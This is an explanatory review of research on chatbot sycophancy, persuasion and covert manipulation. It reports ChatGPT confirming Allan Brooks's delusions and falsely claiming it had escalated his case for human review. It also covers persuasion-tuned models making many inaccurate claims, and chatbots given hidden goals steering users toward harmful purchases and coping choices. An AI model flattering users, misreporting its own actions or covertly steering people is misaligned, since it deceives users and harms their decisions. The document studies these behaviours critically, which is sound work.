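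No researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those in which the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the research gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
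| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The mild level includes fairly trivial failures, such as not correcting a mistaken statistic. At the severe level, the model confirms a delusion or invents information, or the user hands over moral judgement or decisions wholesale. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

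In conversations about beliefs, the most common mechanism by far was sycophantic validation. Users brought a suspicion or a theory, Claude confirmed it with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "100%", and users then built on that. Claude rarely made things up. In conversations about actions, users asked for complete messages to partners or relatives and seemed to send them unchanged. Some came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

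The check on the classifier provides limited reassurance. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's rating, but the scale has only four steps, so a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one step of every human rating except "severe". The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude, which is more or less how Sharma and colleagues present them.

#### What users thought of these conversations

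In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own. This is partly because the classifier counted expressions of regret among those signs. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. That is to be expected if they still held those beliefs, and it means developers can't use the ratings to detect the most serious cases.

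Sharma and colleagues also tested whether preference training rewards disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 replies to each, and used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones among those picked. So at least one developer's reward model neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised them, whatever users' clicks might suggest. A model that already tends to give disempowering answers would probably still do so after training with such a reward model.

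#### Why the logs can't establish cause

Sharma and colleagues can't tell from the transcripts how the replies affected users, because each conversation happened only once, with one set of replies. A man who already believes that his neighbours are spying on him may seek out a chatbot and write to it at length, and the transcript will look the same whether the chatbot deepened his belief or merely failed to change it. The researchers didn't follow users outside the conversations, so they don't know what such a man believed the week before or did the week after. To find out what the replies did, someone would have to randomly assign different replies to similar users at the same point in a conversation.

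The same problem affects the trend over time. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Models may have changed, users may have grown more willing to confide, or different people may have started rating conversations. As models made fewer simple errors, complaints about those errors may also have become rarer, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right.

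### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025 show what a severe case is like, which classifiers and averages barely convey. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the conversations, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes how, over nearly a month, ChatGPT built up Brooks's belief that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. It urged him to alert the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam.

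When Brooks realised that none of it was true, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI had to hear about this. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked whether that was true, it said it had raised the alarm manually. Hours later it added that the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. These claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

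The invented report may be the clearest example of sycophancy in the story. Brooks badly wanted to hear that somebody was dealing with the matter, and ChatGPT told him that somebody was. Assessing this example also requires no theory of delusion, because the company has confirmed that the claim was false.

One case can establish that something is possible. This one also shows that the problem remained after OpenAI withdrew the April update, because the conversations took place later. Unlike a severity rating, a full transcript can reveal who first brought up an idea and how the chatbot responded to each doubt.

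Adler learned of Brooks through a *New York Times* profile, so the million-word transcript can't show how common such episodes are, any more than forum posts about addiction can. It seems very likely that constant encouragement helped keep the delusion going for so long, since each step built on the last reply. But the transcript can't show whether Brooks would have come to believe something similar without that encouragement, because there is no way to observe how he would have responded to a blunter chatbot that May.

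### When agreement is warranted

A good adviser sometimes comforts or agrees, though critics of sycophancy can make it sound as if one should always push back. Someone whose mother died last week may want comfort rather than a second opinion. A woman who wonders if she is overreacting to a boyfriend who reads her messages may need to hear that she isn't, and a chatbot that had learned to find fault with every user would fail her. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to hand over some decisions. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, any more than it is harmful for a patient to follow a doctor's advice.

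In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the advice separately from its content, making some replies warm and informal and others flat and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how far people felt in the right or to their willingness to make amends, but endorsing what they had done affected both. A chatbot can apparently be kind to someone without telling her that she did nothing wrong, so a developer can reduce flattery without making the product cold.

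Because users are sometimes right, counting how often a model agrees with them can't measure sycophancy. Researchers can measure it by keeping the facts the same and changing only what the user believes or which side she is on. If one traveller writes that power banks surely go in the suitcase and another writes that they surely don't, the airline's rule is the same for both, so a model that agrees with both is following the user. Researchers can also write one full account of a quarrel between flatmates and submit it twice, with a different flatmate as "I" each time. If the model sides with the narrator both times, at least one of those agreements was unwarranted. The facts in the account have to stay the same because two people telling their own versions would leave out different things, and a model might reasonably agree with each based on what they included.

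Where there is an independent verdict, researchers can also compare how often a model endorses people in the right and people in the wrong. They subtract one rate from the other, as in the discrimination score, but measure the model's agreement instead of the user's. For example, the models endorsed 51% of blameworthy Reddit authors. If a model with that rate also endorsed 51% of blameless authors, its endorsement would give no indication of who was to blame. If it endorsed 95% of blameless authors, it would be distinguishing the two groups fairly well, though it would still be far too lenient.

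The effect on users calls for the same split:

| Adviser | Certainty of users who are in the right | Certainty of users who are in the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | Rises | Falls |
| Flattering | Rises | Rises |
| Critical | Falls | Falls |

Cheng and colleagues' live experiment compared the bottom two rows of the table without separating the columns. To fill in the rest, researchers could recruit both parties to a real dispute, have a panel hear each side and reach a verdict, and then randomly assign the parties to one of the three advisers. A good adviser would move both parties towards the panel's view, and one of them would probably give it a thumbs down.

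## How AI systems persuade with facts and arguments

Flattery mostly makes people more confident in what they already think, but a chatbot that argues can change their minds. It usually does this by giving them facts, which looks like a legitimate way to persuade. Persuasion means changing beliefs or choices through communication, with or without good reasons, so an experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's opinions is not necessarily evidence of manipulation. That depends on what the chatbot told people and whether they could tell which parts were true.

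### The Levers experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest study of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part in three experiments that used 19 language models and covered 707 political issues.

Each participant first rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, for seven turns and nine minutes on average, and rated the same statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final opinions. For example, if both groups start at 40, and the group that talked to the model ends at 51 while the control group ends at 42, the effect is 9 points, not 11, because answering the same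 question twice can shift an opinion by itself.

The average effect was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know which "levers" would increase it.

| Change to the system | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A reward model picks each reply (open models) | 2.32 |
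| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.26 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

The fourth row compares two prompts. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried storytelling, appeals to the listener's own moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens at length before arguing. The moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

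Personalisation had a much smaller effect than is commonly believed. The models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in later experiments details such as age, education and party, but no version added more than one point. Tailoring may still matter, because every model could already respond to what the person typed, and the experiments tested only what information supplied in advance added to that.

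Most of the change these conversations produce wears off, but some of it lasts. One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In a later study by some of the same researchers, a larger effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months.

#### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The reward model works like Chai's, but it predicts how much a reply would change a person's opinion instead of predicting further messages. Hackenburg and colleagues built it by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. By the same arithmetic as for Chai's hooks, an unusually effective argument that appeared in one draft in ten would reach the user 72% of the time.

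Using a reward model to choose among a model's drafts raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.63 points to the effect of the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that those models' drafts are too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

### More claims, less accuracy

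Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim, 466,769 in all, from about 91,000 of the persuasive conversations to find out what they had in common. They call the number of claims per conversation *information density*. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the prompts, persuasion was about 0.30 points higher for each extra claim.

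A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which Hackenburg and colleagues count as accurate. That is a lenient threshold, and the most persuasive set-ups did worse on it:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other prompts |
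|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

For the left-hand column, the models were instructed to provide high-quality facts and evidence. Other changes that made models more persuasive also came with lower accuracy. The newer GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model made the open models more persuasive but reduced their accuracy slightly, by 2.2 points.

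Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims in a highly persuasive conversation and about one in an average conversation.

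The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, however. Among open models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. The accuracy problem seems to come from particular methods of making models more persuasive, perhaps because a model pushed to produce more facts will generate claims that only look factual.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims are more likely a by-product than a cause of the persuasion. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison is weak evidence about how persuasive a model would be if it lied much more. Their stronger evidence is that, across all the conditions, having more inaccurate claims did not predict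 more persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

### Does density itself change minds?

Levers randomly assigned conversations to a model told to use facts, so it shows that this instruction makes a model more persuasive. It can't show that the number of claims is the reason, because a model with this instruction may also write longer replies, sound more expert and ask fewer questions, and any of these could change minds. Across prompts, the correlation between the density of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its margin of error runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the correlation could be almost zero or almost perfect.

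In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI was more persuasive, and it remained so after the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Finally, the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to human length.

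| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and people felt they had learned less and heard weaker arguments. Their reported enjoyment also fell, but only about half as much. This fits the idea that the density of claims matters. It also suggests diminishing returns, since making 25 fewer claims reduced persuasion by only 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim.

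The restriction still changed length, speed and density together. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the numbers of words and claims in the same statistical model, the number of claims predicted persuasion better, but they had not varied either one independently. To settle whether the claims themselves persuade, an experiment would need to keep length, speed and tone the same and vary only the number of checkable claims.

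Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, did not replicate this result. They gave four newer models the same information prompt and found no overall gain over a plain instruction to persuade. With GPT-4.1, the information prompt moved only 12.7% of participants to the chatbot's side, compared with 17.1% for the plain instruction. One possible reason for the lack of overall gain is that newer models already include many facts without being told to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, almost three times the Levers figure of 0.70. The information prompt may therefore have less to add, but that wouldn't explain why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

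#### True and false claims worked about equally well

Horkheimer feared that people would come to accept reasoning without thinking it through. The debater study contains some of the most direct evidence for this. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and just as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

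People changed their minds in response to what looked like evidence, and seem to have had very little ability to tell good evidence from bad. These are correlations, though, and the setting made claims harder to judge, because participants were in the middle of a chat with a stranger and had little reason to look anything up.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations of why more claims persuade more, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. A person who finds the argument she cares about in a list of thirty-seven is reasoning fairly normally. Horkheimer's description fits the last explanation, in which the number of claims itself impresses her.

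### A test of Habermas's theory

An argument's power to persuade may not depend only on its facts. Habermas distinguished talk aimed at agreement from talk aimed at success, and thought that people reach agreement partly by building trust and mutual understanding. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) looked for signs of this in arguments written by AI models. They used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and give an award to any reply that changes it. Three models wrote counter-arguments to the same posts, and automatic classifiers checked each text for nine social functions, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust and pointing to similarities.

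Nearly every model text expressed trust in the other person, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. Trust was the second rarest of the nine in award-winning human replies. Successful human replies conveyed more knowledge and similarity than unsuccessful ones, and the model texts conveyed less of both.

Dönmez and Falenska then showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with one award-winning human reply and one reply by GPT-3.5. In 83% of cases, most judges thought the GPT-3.5 reply was more likely to change the poster's view. But the human reply had actually changed the poster's view, and nobody knows whether the GPT-3.5 reply would have. The judges were also guessing what would persuade a stranger, not reporting whether their own views had changed. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that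 how persuasive a message seems rarely predicts how well it persuades.

The trust phrases may not even explain the judges' preference, which stayed about the same whether the human reply relied on knowledge or on trust. All three models are several generations old, and the Levers results suggest that later models offer plenty of facts.

A deeper problem with the experiment as a test of Habermas is that his distinction concerns what a speaker is trying to do, while the classifier scores only words. A salesman who says "I understand your perspective" to close a sale will score as highly on trust as a friend who means it. Dönmez and Falenska do show that models reliably produce the *language* of mutual understanding, but on Habermas's theory a manipulator would need to imitate that same language.

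### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, someone told the model to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) instead examined ordinary requests for information and advice. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, on topics from marketing to mental health, and had another model label the persuasive techniques in the replies. Of 7,657 replies generated without an instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one technique. The most common was logical appeal, which appeared in 69% of replies. Among 372 popular human comments on the same questions, 63% used at least one technique and 23% used logical appeal.

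The figure of virtually 100% is less alarming than it sounds because it mostly reflects a broad definition. A chatbot that told the traveller to keep her power bank in the cabin because lithium batteries can catch fire would be making a logical appeal, and she would be better off for it. Poungpeth and colleagues say that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades. No real users took part, so the study couldn't measure changes in opinion.

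Compared with models that had no instructions to persuade, models that did used even more logic and framing but rarely invited the user to reflect. Such invitations were 17.6 percentage points less common, appearing in under 4% of replies. An auditor trying to detect a chatbot that has been instructed to persuade might therefore learn more from a lack of these invitations than from the presence of arguments.

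### How much depends on the test

Ranking models by persuasiveness to decide which ones to watch doesn't work yet, because different tests produce very different rankings. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models. The tasks ranged from arguing for a debatable opinion to tricking another model into donating money. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25 (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation), and among the five most advanced models it was zero.

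Much of the disagreement among tests of AI persuasion arises because a low score can mean either that a model can't persuade or that it won't. On a test that asked for arguments in favour of false statements, GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly because it corrected the statement 64% of the time. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. Dementaviciute and colleagues found moderate agreement among tests of rational persuasion (0.56) and almost none among tests of manipulation (0.03). They consider this pattern tentative because only eight tests were reliable.

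Most of these tests use a language model as the person to persuade, so they don't bear directly on the Levers results. But the results of experiments on people also depend on the set-up. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) had 835 Americans read single texts on ten divisive issues, and GPT-4's texts changed their attitudes no more than a neutral text did. In the Levers experiments, a single text by GPT-4o moved people by about seven points. The models, issues, countries and instructions all differed, so it's hard to say which of these mattered. A claim such as "AI can shift opinions by ten points" is therefore incomplete unless it states which model was used, what it did, for how long, and to whom.

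### The exposure objection

One objection to these experiments is that the participants were paid, whereas real users can close the window, change the subject or never bring up politics. The Levers participants averaged seven turns even though they could have stopped after two for the same fee, but they had come to do a survey about politics.

Following the political scientist John Zaller, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps. A person has to *receive* a message before they can *accept* it, so a campaign's influence is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on them. To measure the first step, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with a bot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (0.9%) said at least two things to the bot. If the conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage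 points, as in their experiments, the average effect on everyone who saw an advertisement is about 0.04 points.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for video advertisements. These estimates deserve less weight because the researchers assume that a chatbot works as well in real life as in a survey, but that an advertisement works only 1% as well, the lowest figure that any of their twelve experts gave. With the experts' median figure of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot.

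#### Eight weeks of ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment that tests the objection much more directly. The researchers built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

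The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how much participants' opinions vary). Eight weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by one.

The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic with many openings and later added features to create more. This low exposure explains only part of the gap, because adjusting for the people who heard no argument roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068, which is still far below 0.36. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings also did not change their minds more. A passing mention in a conversation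 about something else is evidently a weak argument, and the covert mentions totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

The ten-to-one ratio overstates the advantage of the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured the conversation's effect minutes after it ended. If that effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the Levers study, it would be about 0.14 after a month, which is still four times the covert effect.

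Users also found the covert version slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could argue more forcefully but would then be easier to catch. However, they tested a deliberately restrained instruction on one topic, and even a one-point effect could decide a close election.

#### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI can change what people do as well as what they say on a scale. They asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The participants were again paid survey-takers, so the exposure objection still applies.

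Different methods worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was the least effective at getting people to sign (16.2 points), and a mixture of all the techniques was the most effective (23.7). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and signing rose mainly among those who already did. Facts may persuade opponents, while supporters need encouragement to act. This limits what we can infer about behaviour from the Levers results, and it means that a chatbot could affect politics by getting supporters to act, even if it changes no one's opinion.

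#### Where the objection is weaker

The objection that few people are exposed to AI persuasion is strongest for political campaigns, because few people ask a chatbot about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

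It works much less well for advice. The traveller sought out the answer by asking about her power bank, and she was ready to accept it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job or trust a diagnosis does the same. A chatbot that keeps people talking also gets more chances to influence them, which is one way attention capture could make persuasion worse. The field experiment gives this idea little support so far, since people were no more persuaded when the chatbot had more chances to influence them, but its chatbot made only brief asides.

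### When changing someone's mind is legitimate

Chen and colleagues call persuasion a central feature of democratic politics, and a chatbot can help people by changing their minds. If the traveller had been sure that power banks go in the suitcase, showing her the airline's rule would have helped her. Chen and colleagues warn that people could come to rely on chatbots for political information and that someone with an agenda could gain control of those systems.

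Dementaviciute and colleagues make the usual distinction between open, rational persuasion and covert manipulation. The Levers chatbots don't fit neatly into either category, because they openly offered arguments, but in the worst case over 40% of their claims were false. The reward model chose replies by their predicted effect on opinion, with no separate score for truth. On Klenk's account, choosing replies this way makes the system manipulative even in a conversation where every claim is true. This seems right as a judgement of the system, but a person who learned only true and relevant things from it has little reason to complain.

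Persuaders should at least tell the truth, but they can still mislead with accurate statements by leaving out those that point the other way. I suggest that persuading someone with evidence is legitimate only if the persuader takes reasonable care over accuracy, does not hide evidence that would alter the conclusion, and gives the person a fair chance to question the claims. An AI that makes 37 claims in six or seven replies gives the person almost six to check per reply, and few people will check them.

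A user should also know when a chatbot is trying to persuade her. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found, according to its subtitle, that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. Chatbots should still disclose it, because people rightly discount what an advocate tells them and have reason to resist any influence that depends on their not knowing. A barrister may argue one side as hard as she likes because everyone in court knows whose side she is on and another barrister will answer her, but a person alone with a chatbot hears the other side only if she thinks to ask for it.

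## How AI systems steer users towards aims they cannot see

Users may not know that a chatbot is arguing for one side. The company that runs it can give it a goal in the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users don't normally see.

Suppose the traveller asks which power bank to buy, and the company earns a commission on one that costs twice as much as the others. The chatbot could apply emotional pressure by describing a phone that dies at midnight in a strange city. It could present information selectively by praising the expensive model's safety certificate without mentioning that the cheap ones have it too. It could rank the expensive model first. If she then writes to her sister for advice, it could suggest completing "I'm thinking of getting" with "the more reliable one". Every statement might be true, but she doesn't know about the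 commission and would discount them if she did.

The manipulative farewells of companion apps may work in a similar way, but researchers could only guess whether anyone intended them to keep users from leaving. In most of the experiments below, the researchers wrote the hidden goal themselves, so the intention is known. The results show what happens when someone gives a chatbot such a goal, but not how many companies do so.

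### An adviser that works against its user

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, each with one good solution and three harmful ones. Some participants had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others had to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget and had unnecessary features, and one whose low price hid a subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

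Participants rated the four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The neutral version had instructions to serve the user's interests. The second had a secret scoring scheme that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the good one. The third had the same scheme and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

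| Change in the preferred option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden goal. That gap is 26.5 percentage points, compared with 33 in the table.

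The sample is small, with about 39 people in each of the six groups. Each person made three decisions, but one person's decisions are not independent. Counting each person once gives a rough margin of error of 21 points either way, so the 33-point gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 points. That is enough to conclude that the hidden goal made a difference, especially as the gap for emotional problems was about as large, but not to say how much.

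The sample is also too small to support the conclusion that psychological tactics add nothing to the effect of a hidden goal. A ten-point difference between the two manipulative chatbots could easily have gone undetected. The version without the list of tactics also had more than a hidden goal to work from, because both versions received the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the associated vulnerabilities. Evidence about who is most susceptible is weaker still, and the links with unemployment and trust in AI were not statistically significant.

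Every participant in the experiment had an adviser, either one on the user's side or one working against the user. The experiment therefore can't show how either adviser affects the judgement a person would reach alone. The participants also had no money or friendships at stake, and might have been more careful if they had.

Most participants suspected nothing. In the purchasing scenarios, 87% of those whose chatbot had a hidden goal described it as helpful, as did 79% of those whose chatbot also had a list of tactics. Without being asked, 13% of the first group and 29% of the second mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The chatbot with the tactics list relied much more on charm and pleasant feelings than on guilt, which may be why few people objected.

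### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Google DeepMind's research is much larger. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the nine studies that King summarised. The researchers ran one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 participants in total.

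Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, this was how far they supported a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- About a third read six cards that favoured one side.
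- About a third chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. Its instructions told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- The rest chatted with the same model with the same kind of goal, but with explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Participants then gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, ask to see a professional adviser, or spend part of their bonus payment on a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the funds, charities and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

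#### Effects by subject

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 153 people switched to the other fund after reading cards that opposed their first choice and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. After a chat with the model told to manipulate, 327 switched and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Dividing the chatbot's odds by the cards' odds gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards.

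In each cell below, the first number is for the model told to manipulate and the second for the model with only a covert goal.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing opinion grew much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Opinion switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
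| Gave up or risked bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Odds ratios can make effects look larger than they are. In finance, the ratio of 3.44 means that the share of people who switched rose from 35% to 65%. The share rose from 31% to 49% in policy and from 46% to 55% in health.

The effects on actions were smaller. About 34% of people signed the petition after reading the cards, compared with 40% after talking to the model told to manipulate. The share who invested their bonus rose from 52% to 62%. The other four actions showed no statistically clear effect, and two of them were requests to see a professional adviser, which is not harmful.

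These ratios depend heavily on the cards, so they are weak evidence that people are easier to manipulate about money than about health. Among people who didn't start out opposed to the chatbot's side, the model told to manipulate greatly strengthened the opinions of 49% in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health. Health still comes last in the table because the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, had the same effect on 58% of people, while the finance cards had it on only 17%. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards may explain part of the pattern. King's remark that the AI was least effective on health therefore means only that it improved least on the cards there.

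Results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more willing to sign, donate and try supplements, although fewer of them became much more certain of their opinions about policy or health. But the comparisons between countries combine data from all the conditions, so they can't show whether Indian participants responded more to the chatbot or would have been more willing to do these things anyway.

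Participants also rated whether the chatbot's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. In finance, both versions of the model averaged 3.8 out of 5, even though they were secretly promoting one of the funds.

### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues separately measure *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy*, how much talking to it changes people's beliefs or actions. The distinction matters morally because a chatbot that tries to frighten someone into a decision has treated that person badly even if the attempt fails. It also matters in practice because developers can count tactics in transcripts cheaply before releasing a model, while measuring efficacy takes thousands of participants. If the count predicted the effect, developers could skip the efficacy studies.

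The researchers had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the user's sources of information
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

The model told to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given only a covert goal. Yet the first model got 49% of its opponents to switch sides and the second got 46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

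People changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear mainly on people who were already resisting persuasion.

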